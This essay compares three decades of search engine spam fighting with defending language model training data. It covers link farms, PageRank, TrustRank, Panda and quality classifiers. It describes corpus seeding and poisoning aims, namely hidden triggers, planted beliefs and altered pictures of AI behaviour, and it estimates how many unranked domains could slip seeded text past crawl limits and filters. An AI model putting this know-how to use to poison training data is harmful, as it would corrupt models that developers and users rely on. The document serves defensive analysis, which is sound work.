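# Search engine spam fighting as a precedent for defending AI training data

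## Web spam, search ranking and training crawls

Web spam consists of pages and links that people make to manipulate search engines rather than to serve readers. It is nearly as old as web search. By the mid-1990s, site owners were loading pages with irrelevant words to appear in more results. Search companies have worked against spam ever since, using detection software, published rules, penalties and some manual review.

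Developers of language models now depend on the same open web as search engines. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of text by training on a very large body of existing text, its training corpus. Much of that text usually comes from a training crawl, a mass download of web pages. Anyone can publish a page, and so can try to place text where a future model will learn from it. Search companies have dealt with such publishers the longest, so their methods are an obvious place to look for defences. How well those methods work for training data depends on how search engines and language model training each use a page.

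### A page in a search engine

In its guide for site owners, Google divides search into crawling, indexing and serving results. Suppose a shop publishes a page about bicycle repair. Google's crawler, Googlebot, must first find the page's address, usually through a link on a page already on its list or through a list of pages the owner submits. Software sets how often Googlebot visits each site and how many pages it fetches there. The owner can refuse Googlebot with a robots.txt file, a short set of instructions to crawlers. When Googlebot fetches the page, it runs the page's scripts in a recent version of Chrome, so Google gets roughly what a visitor would see.

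In the next stage, indexing, Google's software analyses a page's text, title and images, groups it with pages that have similar content, and picks the most representative page in the group to show. It also records signals such as language and country. Google does not guarantee that it will index any given page.

When someone enters a query, the search engine finds matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device. *Adversarial Web Search*, a survey of the field by Castillo and Davison (2010), describes ranking as a combination of a page's relevance to the query and its authority, which doesn't depend on the query. The survey also notes that search engines had begun to use data on which results users click or skip to improve ranking.

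### A page in a training corpus

Many language model developers use web crawls made by others. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes regular crawls of the web. Common Crawl says its August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages. It favours sites with high harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when other sites can reach a site through fewer links, and takes more pages from higher-scoring sites. Apart from some measures against spam, its staff leave it to users of the data to judge the content.

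Common Crawl stores a page's HTML as the server sends it, mostly without the style sheets that set colours and positions, and it runs no scripts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that adverts loaded by a script therefore never reach the extracted text. But if a separate style sheet turns some words white on a white background, those words look like any others in the archive.

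The developer then filters the crawl data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for each step. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases and extracted the plain text. They then applied a blocklist of spam and adult web addresses, rules on length, symbols, repetition and common spam phrases, and a language detector that kept only English. These filters removed 84.6 percent of the documents and left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies, cut the pool to 9.7 billion. The team kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near copies, so a newer copy with small changes can displace the original.

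The team then weighted the remaining pages by topic and quality. One classifier sorted them into 24 topics, and another, a small model that scores page quality, split each topic into 20 tiers. To set the proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each predicted the correct answers to test questions, fitted a regression to the results and solved for the mixture with the best predicted score. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start, though much of what was removed was duplicate text. Web pages supplied 76 percent of the mix's tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

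Other pipelines use the same steps in a different order. *CuraWeb* (2026) runs exact deduplication before its blocklist. Deduplication reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and the list of spam and adult domains then removes only about 5 percent of those. *K2-V2* (2025) adds line-by-line cleaning and the removal of personal information.

| Step | Search engine: who decides, on what evidence | Training corpus: who decides, on what evidence |
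|---|---|---|
| Fetch | The search company, from links, submitted lists and the site's responses | Often Common Crawl, from link centrality and the date of the last fetch |
| Keep | The search company, from the rendered page and its near copies | The model developer, from the address, the extracted text and its near copies |
| Prefer | The search company, afresh for each query, from the query, the page and the user's situation | The model developer, once per corpus, from topic, quality score and the test results of small models |
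| Learn from the outcome | The search company, from what users click | The model developer, from the finished model's behaviour, which rarely points back to a single page |

### What counts as web spam

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), by the Stanford computer scientists Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, gives the standard academic definition of spamming: any deliberate action meant to win a page "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance" given its true value.

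"Web Spam Taxonomy" divides spam techniques into boosting and hiding. Boosting raises a page's ranking through its words or through links. A classic measure of relevance multiplies a term's frequency on the page by its rarity in the whole collection. In the paper's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and occurs in 4 of 40 documents, so the page scores 6/30 × 40/4 = 2 for that term. Pasting in "apple" six more times raises the score to 12/36 × 10, or about 3.3, though the page is no more useful than before. Hiding conceals the boosting from visitors and from the search company's staff. A spammer might print the extra words in the background colour, serve the crawler a different page from the one visitors get, or redirect visitors elsewhere before the page appears.

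Search engine optimization (SEO) is any work to make a site rank higher. Legitimate SEO is harder to separate from spam than the definition of spam implies. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also count as spam every action intended to boost ranking without improving the page. The trade blog Search Engine Roundtable, responding to an early version of their work in *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* (2004), questioned whether adding a keyword to a company's title tag would then be spam. The objection is fair, since search companies tolerate many such changes. Castillo and Davison take an older test from a 2001 taxonomy by Alan Perkins. It exempts "anything that would still be done if search engines did not exist" and anything a search engine has permitted in writing, so the line depends partly on the search company's own rules.

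Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google's spam policy, which used to define spam as a kind of web content, now defines it as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems. According to PPC Land, Google made explicit on 15 May 2026 that the policy also covers generative AI responses in Search. By then, Gizmodo noted, some publishers had begun to talk about "generative engine optimization". The policy sets conditions for appearing in Google's own search products and does not limit what other developers may train on.

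Castillo and Davison treat spam and quality as independent. A dull, badly written page by someone with no interest in rankings is poor but not spam, while a good site can use forbidden tricks, as BMW's German site did before Google temporarily removed it from its index in 2006. A page can also be false without being spam, as when a hobbyist writes in good faith that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Search companies can work with these distinctions because manipulation tends to leave traces outside the wording, such as strange links or two versions of one page. In training, however, the same sentence has the same effect on the model whether its writer believed it or planted it.

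### Corpus seeding

Corpus seeding is publishing text on the web so that future models will be trained on it and changed by it. Unlike web spam, it has no undeserved rank in its definition, because a corpus has no top position to steal, and the purpose may be benign. Researchers usually call the hostile form poisoning. It has three main aims:

- **A hidden trigger:** the publisher wants the model to behave normally until a chosen phrase appears in its input, and then to do something else, such as produce nonsense.
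- **A changed belief:** the publisher wants the model to repeat a claim or favour a product, for instance to recommend one car maker over another.
- **A changed picture of AI systems:** the publisher writes about how AIs think and behave so that a model trained on the text will take on some of that character.

Attacks with different aims use different text, and a training pipeline may treat those texts differently. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this rewriting on seeded passages, it removed the signal from the less natural strings, including those meant to make a model useless on demand, but about two-thirds of the belief-changing claims kept their meaning.

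Whoever seeds a corpus has little direct control over the outcome. Graf and colleagues studied comments posted on other people's sites, where the site owner controls posting, the crawl operator controls capture and the model developer controls filtering. They therefore estimated an inclusion probability, the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in the final corpus, as a product:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

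With their measurements, this comes to 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. The estimate is based on simulated comments in stored copies of real pages and a single filtering pipeline, *Olmo 3*'s. It may be too high, since some sites block automated posting in ways that stored copies don't show. Still, posting a comment costs almost nothing, and an attacker may need only a few hundred documents to get through the filters.

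### The analogy as an argument

The case for borrowing from search engines can be put as three premises:

1. Search companies and model developers both sort an open web by automatic signals.
2. Both face publishers who adapt to those signals.
3. Both have similar evidence about a page and similar remedies against it.

If all three hold, about three decades of spam fighting should tell model developers fairly directly what will work.

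The premise about automatic sorting is the safest. Neither search engines nor AI developers can check billions of pages by hand, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated from hand-checked samples from 2002 and 2003 that 10 to 15 percent of web content was spam. Developers also can't easily rely only on carefully maintained collections, because those are small. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04 percent of the tokens in the *Olmo 3* mix.

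Search spammers have long adapted to changes in ranking. Castillo and Davison recount that they first manipulated words and addresses, turned to links when search engines began counting them, and then spread into comment sections and wikis. Spammers did not know the ranking formula, so they tried to game every signal they suspected it used. People who seed training corpora are in some ways better placed, because several open projects publish their filters and a publisher can run a draft through the classifier that will score it. But they get feedback much more slowly. A spammer can check a page's rank at any time, while someone seeding a corpus has to wait for a new model and then guess which text affected it. Graf and colleagues show that seeding through comments is feasible, but this is weaker evidence of adaptation than the record of spammers changing tactics.

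The third premise is the most doubtful. Developers have some of the same evidence as search companies, including addresses, text and duplicates, and Common Crawl publishes a map of links among some 120 million domains. But search companies also look beyond the text. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* explains that a low-quality page may contain all the right words, so Google's language systems could not identify unhelpful pages by their content, and that the signs lie in the tactics behind them. When a quality classifier scores a page for training, it has little besides the extracted text. Graf and colleagues' results are consistent with the concern that text alone is not enough to detect manipulation. Of the captured pages with planted comments, 5.5 percent passed the filters, compared with 7.2 percent with the original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues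 did not consider significant.

The remedies also differ. Google can lower a site in its results or remove it, and the next query reflects the change. A developer can leave a page out of the next corpus, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it may require retraining from scratch.

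## Link farms and link-based trust

A page's author controls what it says, but in principle other people decide whether to link to it. Search engines therefore came to count links as votes, which is why spammers fake them. Common Crawl also uses a link score in choosing pages, so faked links could affect training data too.

### PageRank and the gain from a farm

The best-known link score is PageRank, which Google's founders devised for their search engine. It rates a page by the number and scores of the pages linking to it. Imagine a surfer who follows a random link on the current page with probability c, and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. For a page x on a web of N pages:

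p(x) = c × Σ p(y)/out(y) + (1 − c)/N

The sum runs over the pages y that link to x, and out(y) is the number of links on page y, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The constant c, called the damping factor, is usually 0.85. The last term comes from the random jumps and is added for every page, even one with no incoming links.

A link farm is a group of pages or sites that link to each other or to a target to raise the target's rank. It works because each new page receives a small score simply by existing, and the page's owner can pass most of that score to the target.

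Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, calculated how much a spammer can gain this way. In their star-shaped farm, k boosting pages link only to the target, and the target links back to each of them. Some score may also reach the target from outside, for instance through links that the spammer has posted on an unmoderated bulletin board. Call this outside contribution L, the target's score p and the score of each boosting page b. The PageRank formula then gives two equations:

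b = cp/k + (1 − c)/N

p = L + ckb + (1 − c)/N

Substituting for b in the equation for p gives p = L + c²p + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N. Moving c²p to the left and dividing by 1 − c² gives the target's score:

p = L/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85, a farm of 1,000 boosting pages that receives no links from outside gives its target a score of 851/(1.85N), or about 460/N. A page without incoming links scores 0.15/N, so the farm multiplies the target's score by about 3,000, regardless of the size of the web. Part of the gain comes from the target's links back to the boosting pages, which return score to the target that would otherwise be lost. Without those links, the multiple would be 851.

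Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also show that no other way of linking the same pages gives the target a higher score. Spammers can do better only by adding pages or by cooperating. If two spammers, each with 1,000 boosting pages, link their targets to each other and remove the targets' links to the boosting pages, both targets' scores rise from about 460/N to 851/N. The main limit is the money and time needed to register domains and host the pages.

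### Trust from hand-checked seeds

One defence is to stop giving every page a score for existing. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a version of PageRank in which the surfer's random jumps lead only to sites that a person has checked. It relies on an observation about the web: people who make good pages seldom link to spam. TrustRank works as follows:

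1. Run PageRank with every link reversed. Sites from which a surfer can reach many others now score high, which makes them useful starting points.
2. Have a person inspect the highest-scoring sites and keep the reputable ones as seeds.
3. Divide a total score of 1 equally among the seeds and give every other site zero.
4. Pass 85 percent of each site's score along its links, split equally among them, and give the seeds the other 15 percent. Repeat about 20 times.

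A farm with no links from outside now gets no trust, however many pages it has. To gain trust, a spammer has to obtain links from sites that the seeds link to, directly or indirectly. One way is to post links on message boards. Another is to build a "honey pot", a set of pages, such as copies of Unix documentation, that other sites link to because they are useful and that contain hidden links to spam.

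Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the AltaVista search engine's full August 2003 index, whose pages they grouped into 31 million sites. Their initial seed selection picked up spam sites, because many spammers had copied an entire web directory and so linked to a great many sites. The team took the top 25,000 candidates and dropped those that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They inspected 1,250 of these and kept 178, all run by an identifiable institution or company.

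To measure the result, they ranked all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 buckets, each holding 5 percent of the total score. They drew 50 sites from each bucket and found 748 of the 1,000 usable, including 135 spam sites. The second PageRank bucket held 665 of the highest-scoring sites on the web, and almost 20 percent of the usable sites sampled from it were spam. When the team sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five buckets contained almost no spam.

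TrustRank was much less useful lower in the ranking. Of the sample sites in the top ten TrustRank buckets, 86 percent were good, compared with 82 percent of the whole sample, and those ten buckets contained only 55 percent of the good sites. Gyöngyi alone labeled the sample, having learned to identify spam by watching search company staff. Of the 31 million sites, 13.2 million had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them all a score of zero, whether they were honest or spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not think this mattered much for search, since such sites rank low anyway.

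### Detecting farms

TrustRank is used to find good sites, while spam mass, which *Link Spam Alliances* also describes, is a way to find pages that benefit from link farms. It requires computing PageRank twice, first as usual to get a score p, and then with random jumps only to known good pages to get p′. A page's relative spam mass is (p − p′)/p, the fraction of its score that does not come from the good pages.

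For the target of the 1,000-page farm with no outside links, that fraction is 1. Outside links from good pages lower it. If they contributed L = 100/N, the target's score would rise to about 820/N and its spam mass would fall to 56 percent. The measure is therefore best at finding very large farms with few links from good pages. It picked out 25,000 sites in the same AltaVista index, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina found that about 95 percent of them were targets of such farms. They did not report how many farms it missed.

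*Identifying Link Farm Spam Pages* (Wu and Davison, 2005) describes a program that detects link farms without a list of good pages. Members of a farm tend to exchange links, so many of the sites that link to a member also receive links from it. The program lists the domains that link to a page and the domains the page links to, leaving out the page's own. It marks the page if at least three domains appear in both lists. It then marks any page that links to three or more marked pages, and repeats this step until it finds no more. Finally, it deletes the links between marked pages and recomputes the ranking, but keeps the pages in the index.

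Wu and Davison ran the program on more than 2.1 million pages collected for 412 queries and asked 28 people to judge results for 20 of the queries. The judges found 72.6 percent of the program's top-ten results relevant, compared with 23.6 percent for HITS, a link-based algorithm that scores only the pages collected for a given query. An improved version of HITS reached 42.8 percent.

A larger test used about 20 million pages on 317,640 domains from the Swiss search engine search.ch, whose staff also supplied a list of 732 known spam sites. The program marked 730 of those sites, but it marked 70,401 domains in total, 22 percent of the collection, including some that were plainly legitimate. For example, it marked the Swiss federal government's portal because the portal exchanges links with the national library and other public bodies. Deleting links rather than whole sites limited the damage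 from such mistakes. The portal stayed among the highest-ranked sites because many unrelated sites linked to it, while most of the known spam sites fell into the bottom two of ten score groups.

Google's best-known action against manipulated links was an algorithm change in April 2012, soon known as Penguin. Google (2012) announced it as a change aimed at web spam in general that would lower the rankings of sites breaking its guidelines. Its examples were a page stuffed with keywords and a page of garbled text with links unrelated to its subject. Google did not disclose the signals it used, to avoid helping spammers. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012), the change had mainly hit sites with too many low-quality links pointing to them.

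Google estimated that Penguin changed the results of 3.1 percent of English queries enough for a regular user to notice. The share was about 3 percent in German, Chinese and Arabic and 5 percent in Polish, one of the more heavily spammed languages. These figures do not measure how much spam Penguin removed or how many honest sites it hurt.

### Harmonic centrality in Common Crawl

Common Crawl faces a smaller problem than a search company. It has no results to rank, but it can fetch only a fraction of the pages it knows about. According to Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, a talk for language researchers, an average monthly crawl of 3 billion pages contained links to more than 25 billion different addresses. Common Crawl used PageRank in its first crawler, then relied on rankings and addresses donated by the search engine blekko. Since 2017 it has used harmonic centrality. Boldi and Vigna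 (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define the harmonic centrality of a site x as

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum runs over all other sites y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to x adds nothing.

Suppose someone launches a new site and builds 1,000 farm sites that link to it. If nobody else links to the farm, each farm site adds 1 to the new site's score, for a total of 1,000. Links among the farm sites add nothing, because each is already one step away from the new site. Links from the new site back to the farm also add nothing, whereas under PageRank they more than tripled the new site's gain.

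Now suppose the new site instead gets a single link from a hub, a well-connected site that 30 million other sites can reach in three steps on average. All of them can now reach the new site in one more step. If each was exactly three steps from the hub, it is now four steps from the new site and adds 1/4, for a total of 7.5 million. If the distances vary around the same average, the total is higher. For example, one site two steps from the hub and another four steps away add 1/3 + 1/5, or 0.53, while two sites three steps away add 0.5. So the link adds at least 7.5 million points, the equivalent of 7,500 such farms. An established site would gain less, since many of the 30 million could probably reach it already.

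Harmonic centrality is vulnerable to single well-placed links. Under PageRank, a hub with a million links passes only a millionth of its vote through each, but under harmonic centrality every site it links to gets the full benefit of the short route. One such link is therefore a much better way to raise a site's harmonic centrality than a link farm. Common Crawl's crawler respects "nofollow", a mark that sites can use to disown a link, so some planted links may be useless.

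Nagel calls harmonic centrality more robust against link spam than PageRank, and Common Crawl described it as less influenced by spam when it released a graph of 385 million hosts in 2017. Cui, Sparkman and colleagues (2018) tested a similar claim in *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls*. They ranked the domains in two academic crawls, one of 6.3 billion pages and one of a billion, and opened the top 1,000 under each method in a browser. PageRank's top 1,000 included more than 30 spam domains, at least one of them in the top ten. Ranking domains by the number of other domains linking to them cut the spam to between a quarter and a third of that. Ranking them by the number of domains exactly two steps away left one spam domain in the larger crawl and two in the smaller.

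The two-step count differs from harmonic centrality, but both reward a site for having many other sites a short distance away. The simple count's success is more surprising, because Boldi and Vigna describe counting incoming links as easy to spam. Spamming it is probably harder when the links must come from different domains, which cost money, rather than just different pages.

### Search marketers and the web graph

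Common Crawl publishes its scores, and people who work in SEO have started using them to compare a site with its competitors and to choose where to seek links. In a January post, Common Crawl (2026) described a free tool by the SEO consultant Metehan Yesilyurt that shows how the scores of about 18 million domains changed between 2023 and 2025. The post's author, who also works in SEO, advises that one link from a site deep in the web's core could do more than dozens from isolated sites. This advice is consistent with the formula for harmonic centrality, but the post wrongly defines a high-scoring domain as one that can reach many others. In the formula, the others must be able to reach it, so adding outgoing links would not raise a site's own score. In March 2026, Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) announced the organization's own lookup tool for tracking a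 domain's scores over time.

The practitioners reason that a higher score brings more frequent crawling, which puts more copies of a site's pages in the archives and so gives the site a larger share of training data. The last step is doubtful because developers who deduplicate across crawls, as the *Olmo 3* team did, reduce repeated captures of an unchanged page to one document. A high score can still help a site with many different pages, because Common Crawl will take more of them.

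There is little evidence so far that any of this changes what models recommend. Common Crawl notes that the domains with the highest scores, such as Wikipedia and YouTube, are also among those that language models cite most. It thinks this is most likely because the sites are genuinely authoritative, though their heavy presence in training data may also contribute. It also reports preliminary figures from Brie Moreau, a marketer who has processed over 2 million citations in AI answers. AI systems cited pages ranked first on Google 46 to 48 percent of the time and pages ranked tenth about 19 to 20 percent of the time. But these figures concern search rankings, and systems that fetch live pages while answering would show the same pattern regardless of what they learned in training.

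Still, the post shows people adapting to a signal that affects what enters training corpora. Most of them presumably want customers and don't intend to poison anything, but a hostile publisher can look up the same scores.

### From crawl budget to corpus

Link scores matter most to publishers with very large sites. Nagel reports that in 2022 Common Crawl allowed up to 35 million addresses from a top domain. It still allowed up to 1,000 from a domain ranked below about 64 million or one that the crawler had never seen. These limits do not guarantee that the crawler will find or fetch the pages. It looks for new addresses through links, home pages and the page lists that sites publish, and it checks the lists of low-ranked domains only some of the time.

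A place at the bottom of the ranking is worth almost nothing to a search spammer, but an allowance of 1,000 pages may be useful to someone seeding a corpus, because an attack may need only a few hundred documents in the final corpus. Graf and colleagues measured a 5.5 percent pass rate for pages with planted comments. At that rate, 1,000 pages from one unranked domain would leave 55 documents, and about six such domains would supply 300. Pages written for the attack might pass at a higher or lower rate than ordinary pages with a comment added.

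The owner of the 1,000 farm sites in the earlier example could therefore ignore links almost entirely. Linking all the sites to one target would add 1,000 to that target's harmonic centrality, while putting text on every site would give the owner a combined allowance of up to a million pages.

Nagel thinks that spam is part of the web and that some of it may remain in the data, although the crawler now caps subdomains after encountering a vast spam cluster in 2017. Cui and colleagues give a practical reason for tolerating spam, which is that a spam site does little harm if the crawler gives it a small crawl budget. The crawler can fetch the site as slowly as an obscure personal page and leave later classifiers to decide whether it belongs in the search index.

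In training pipelines, those later filters mostly examine addresses and text. Common Crawl's plain-text files contain no links. It stores links in separate files, which users request about half as often as the text files. Developers who start from the raw pages have the links, but the *Olmo 3* pipeline does not use them for filtering or weighting. A page from a domain with a very low link score can therefore do as well in that pipeline as a page from a well-connected domain, provided the crawler fetched it.

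Developers could change this, since Common Crawl publishes link scores by domain and a pipeline could attach them to each document. Detecting link farms would probably be of limited help, though. Spam mass finds pages whose high PageRank comes largely from spam, and a seeded page need not have a high PageRank. Wu and Davison's method would catch seeded sites only if they exchanged links. A search engine can apply that method mildly, by deleting suspect links and ranking each site on the rest, but a filter that makes no other use of links can only drop the marked pages or give them less weight. In the Swiss test, that would have affected more than a fifth of the domains, including the government portal.

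TrustRank looks more promising because it would give unknown sites a low score without proof that they are spam. But it would do the same to honest sites that nobody links to, and in 2003 more than 40 percent of sites had no incoming links. Search engines lose little by ranking those sites low, since few searchers would have seen them anyway, but a training corpus would lose their text. Developers who already discard most of a crawl might accept that loss, though it would fall on small and new sites, even well-written ones. Spammers could also still place their material on a site that others already trust, as they have done against TrustRank from the start.

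## Content farms, Panda and quality classifiers

Link analysis is of little use against content farms, sites that mass-produce cheap articles to match what people search for. These sites don't need forged links, and their articles are original and grammatical and match their headlines, but offer readers very little. To demote them, search companies had to judge quality directly. Developers who filter a training crawl have much the same task, and many now use a quality classifier for it.

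### The business around 2010

Demand Media, founded in 2006, was the best-known content farm company. It ran several sites, including eHow, which published how-to guides. Its software chose topics from what people were searching for, and freelancers wrote them up. According to CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*, the company had more than 10,000 freelancers, who produced over 5,700 articles and videos a day in the second quarter of 2010. The journalism institute Poynter put their pay at $15 an article and $20 a video.

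Advertising paid for the articles. CNNMoney's *Unprofitable Demand Media files for IPO* (2010) reported that Demand earned an average of $11.81 per 1,000 page views on its own sites and $3.39 on its partners' sites. At the higher rate, an article covered its writer's fee after about 1,270 views and could keep earning for years. Demand calculated that one batch of articles from 2008 had returned 58 percent in just under two years. But the company as a whole lost $22 million in 2009, on revenue of $198 million.

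Demand relied on Google for both readers and money. Advertising arrangements with Google brought in 26 percent of its revenue in early 2010. When Demand filed to go public that August, Search Engine Land's *Demand Media’s IPO* predicted that Google would change its algorithm to weed out more low-quality content, and said that Demand had more to lose than most publishers.

Some content farm articles were useful. Fortune (2011) noted that Demand published helpful guides to wedding showers alongside instructions for putting on a Speedo. This mixture made content farms hard to deal with. Thin articles contain nothing forbidden, and a rule strict enough to catch them all would probably also catch many legitimate short pages.

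### Panda

On 24 February 2011, Google announced a ranking change that became known as Panda. Google said in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) that the change noticeably affected 11.8 percent of queries in the United States. That was nearly four times the share of English queries that Penguin affected a year later. Panda targeted sites that added little value, copied other sites or were "just not very useful". Google did not name the sites, but the Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) linked the change to Google's months of work against content farms such as eHow.

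Panda could lower the rankings of a whole site. Google warned in *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (May 2011) that poor content on some parts of a site could hurt the rankings of the rest. A good guide on a content farm could therefore rank lower because of the thousands of poor articles around it. Google advised site owners to remove weak pages, merge them into better ones or move them to another domain.

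Google kept its ranking signals secret, as it later did with Penguin, but it published 23 questions of the kind that its engineers asked themselves when writing such algorithms. They included "Would you trust the information in this article?", "Would you be comfortable giving this site your credit card details?" and "Would you expect to see the article in a printed magazine, encyclopedia or book?" A reader can answer some of the 23 from the article alone, such as whether it contains spelling mistakes. About a third concern the site or its publisher, such as whether the site has many overlapping articles on one topic or whether many outside writers mass-produce its content.

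Google did not explain how software could answer these questions, and conceded that writing such an algorithm was "a much harder task" than listing them. In 2012 Navneet Panda, the engineer the change was named after, applied to patent a method that compares the number of links to a site with the number of searches for it by name, and uses the ratio to adjust the ranking of all the site's pages. It is unclear whether the 2011 change used this method, but neither number can be worked out from the text of an article.

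Google's evidence that Panda worked came from a browser extension, launched a week earlier, that let people block sites from their search results. Panda did not use the extension's data, yet it affected 84 percent of the several dozen sites that people blocked most. This is good evidence that Panda demoted sites people disliked, but little evidence of how many good sites it also demoted, because the comparison covered only the most-blocked sites.

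In April, the Google engineer Amit Singhal (2011) announced that Panda now covered English-language searches worldwide. In some clear-cut cases, Google had also begun to use data on which sites users blocked, so agreement with that data was no longer an independent check on Panda. The new signals affected about 2 percent of American queries. By August, Google had extended Panda to more languages, and *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that it typically affected 6 to 9 percent of queries.

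Site owners complained on Google's forum and elsewhere that sites which had copied their articles now ranked above the originals. Singhal replied that the algorithm had proved very accurate in testing. He wrote that Google would make no manual exceptions but would consider complaints when refining the algorithm. Some complaints were probably misdirected, because Google made more than a dozen other ranking changes in the weeks after the launch and said that some owners had wrongly blamed Panda for their effects. Neither of Google's posts gave an error rate, so outsiders could not tell how often the complainants were right.

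### Scaled content abuse

By the 2020s, language models could do the work of Demand's freelancers. Google already had a spam policy against automatically generated content, but it had become hard to tell whether software alone had written a low-quality page. In March 2024 the company broadened the rule to cover "scaled content abuse", as Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains. Scaled content abuse means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users, whether people, software or both write them. The rule allows a shop to publish 500 useful product guides written by a language model, but it prohibits useless guides produced in order to rank, even if a publisher pays freelancers to write them.

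The rule depends on volume and purpose. It fits corpus seeding badly because someone who publishes hundreds of pages for a future model to learn from may not care how they rank. A developer could still check for volume by counting similar pages on each site. In the same post, Google said its main ranking systems mostly work on individual pages but also use some signals about the whole site.

### Labels for training text

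Developers of training corpora have also faced the content farm problem. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish language model, explains that rule-based filters let through grammatical but worthless text, such as gambling pages, advertising and SEO copy. Developers usually respond by training a classifier on examples of good and ordinary text. These classifiers differ mainly in where the examples come from.

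OpenAI built an influential early quality classifier to filter GPT-3's training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how the classifier was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and an earlier collection of selected web pages from raw Common Crawl text. OpenAI then favoured Common Crawl pages that resembled the selected material, while keeping a few that didn't.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), known as DCLM, used different examples of good text. Some came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses. The rest were questions and their top-rated answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Random web pages served as examples of ordinary text. The classifier is a fastText model, small enough to run on billions of pages. It represents every word and every pair of neighbouring words as a list of numbers,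 averages the lists across the page, and turns the average into a probability that the page belongs with the good examples. The DCLM team kept the top-scoring 10 percent of pages.

A high score therefore means that a page resembles questions and answers, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out. Good writing of other kinds can score low. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same sources and found that it gave many well-formed, informative pages a probability of zero. The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles, and other text not in question-and-answer form, as low quality.

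FineWeb-Edu is an educational subset of FineWeb, a large web corpus. Its developers used a language model, Meta's Llama 3, to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). The instructions award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and a clear style, among other things, but none for factual accuracy. The developers then trained a small model on 410,000 of the ratings, ran it over the whole corpus and kept pages that scored at least 3, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

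On the remaining 50,000 rated pages, the small model had an F1 score of 82 percent at telling pages above the threshold from those below. F1 combines the share of good pages a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are good. Llama 3's ratings determined which pages counted as good, so the score measures only how well the small model matched Llama 3.

The Turkish developers added one more stage. A language model scored about 6,000 pages, a mid-sized model learned from those scores, and a fastText model learned from some 480,000 of the mid-sized model's keep-or-discard decisions. The fastText model agreed with the mid-sized model on 94.4 percent of new decisions and ran about 90 times as fast. But the mid-sized model had matched the language model's scores exactly on only 70.7 percent of pages, though it came within one point on 93.9 percent. None of these figures measures how often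 a careful reader would agree with the models.

Dolma 3, the corpus behind *Olmo 3*, starts from DCLM's recipe and adds two collections of chatbot conversations to the examples of good text. The final mix leaves out text from the lowest quality tiers and repeats text from the highest, so the classifier can increase a page's influence as well as remove the page. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) adopts the same twenty-tier system with a new classifier.

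Developers judge these filters mostly by how well the resulting models perform. Training a test model on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised its score from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of science questions. The Beam team reports that its classifier made training 1.35 times as efficient as DCLM's did, measured on general web text. A filter that removes worthless text will probably produce real gains like these. But a filter that lets in a false claim about an obscure subject will do just as well if no test question covers that claim.

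### Pages without their sites

All of these classifiers score each document separately. A pipeline that relies on them would score 20,000 articles from one content farm independently, and the better articles would pass the filter. If the only worry is poor writing, this may be better than Panda's approach, because a developer who drops a whole site loses whatever good text it held, while a search engine can send the reader to a better site. If the worry is manipulation, separate scoring is a weakness, because much of the evidence is in what a site's pages have in common.

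*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) shows how much it helps to examine a whole site when looking for machine-written text. The method takes 15 pages from each site and runs each through Binoculars, a detector that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. A simple classifier then uses nine values describing the spread of the 15 scores to decide whether the site is mostly machine-written. He and Govindan trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 sites archived in 2014, before modern language models, and 1,172 copies of such sites in which a language model had replaced the main text.

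| Pages examined per site | Human-written sites wrongly flagged | Machine-written sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70% | 15.2% |
| 15 | 0.12% | 1.5% |

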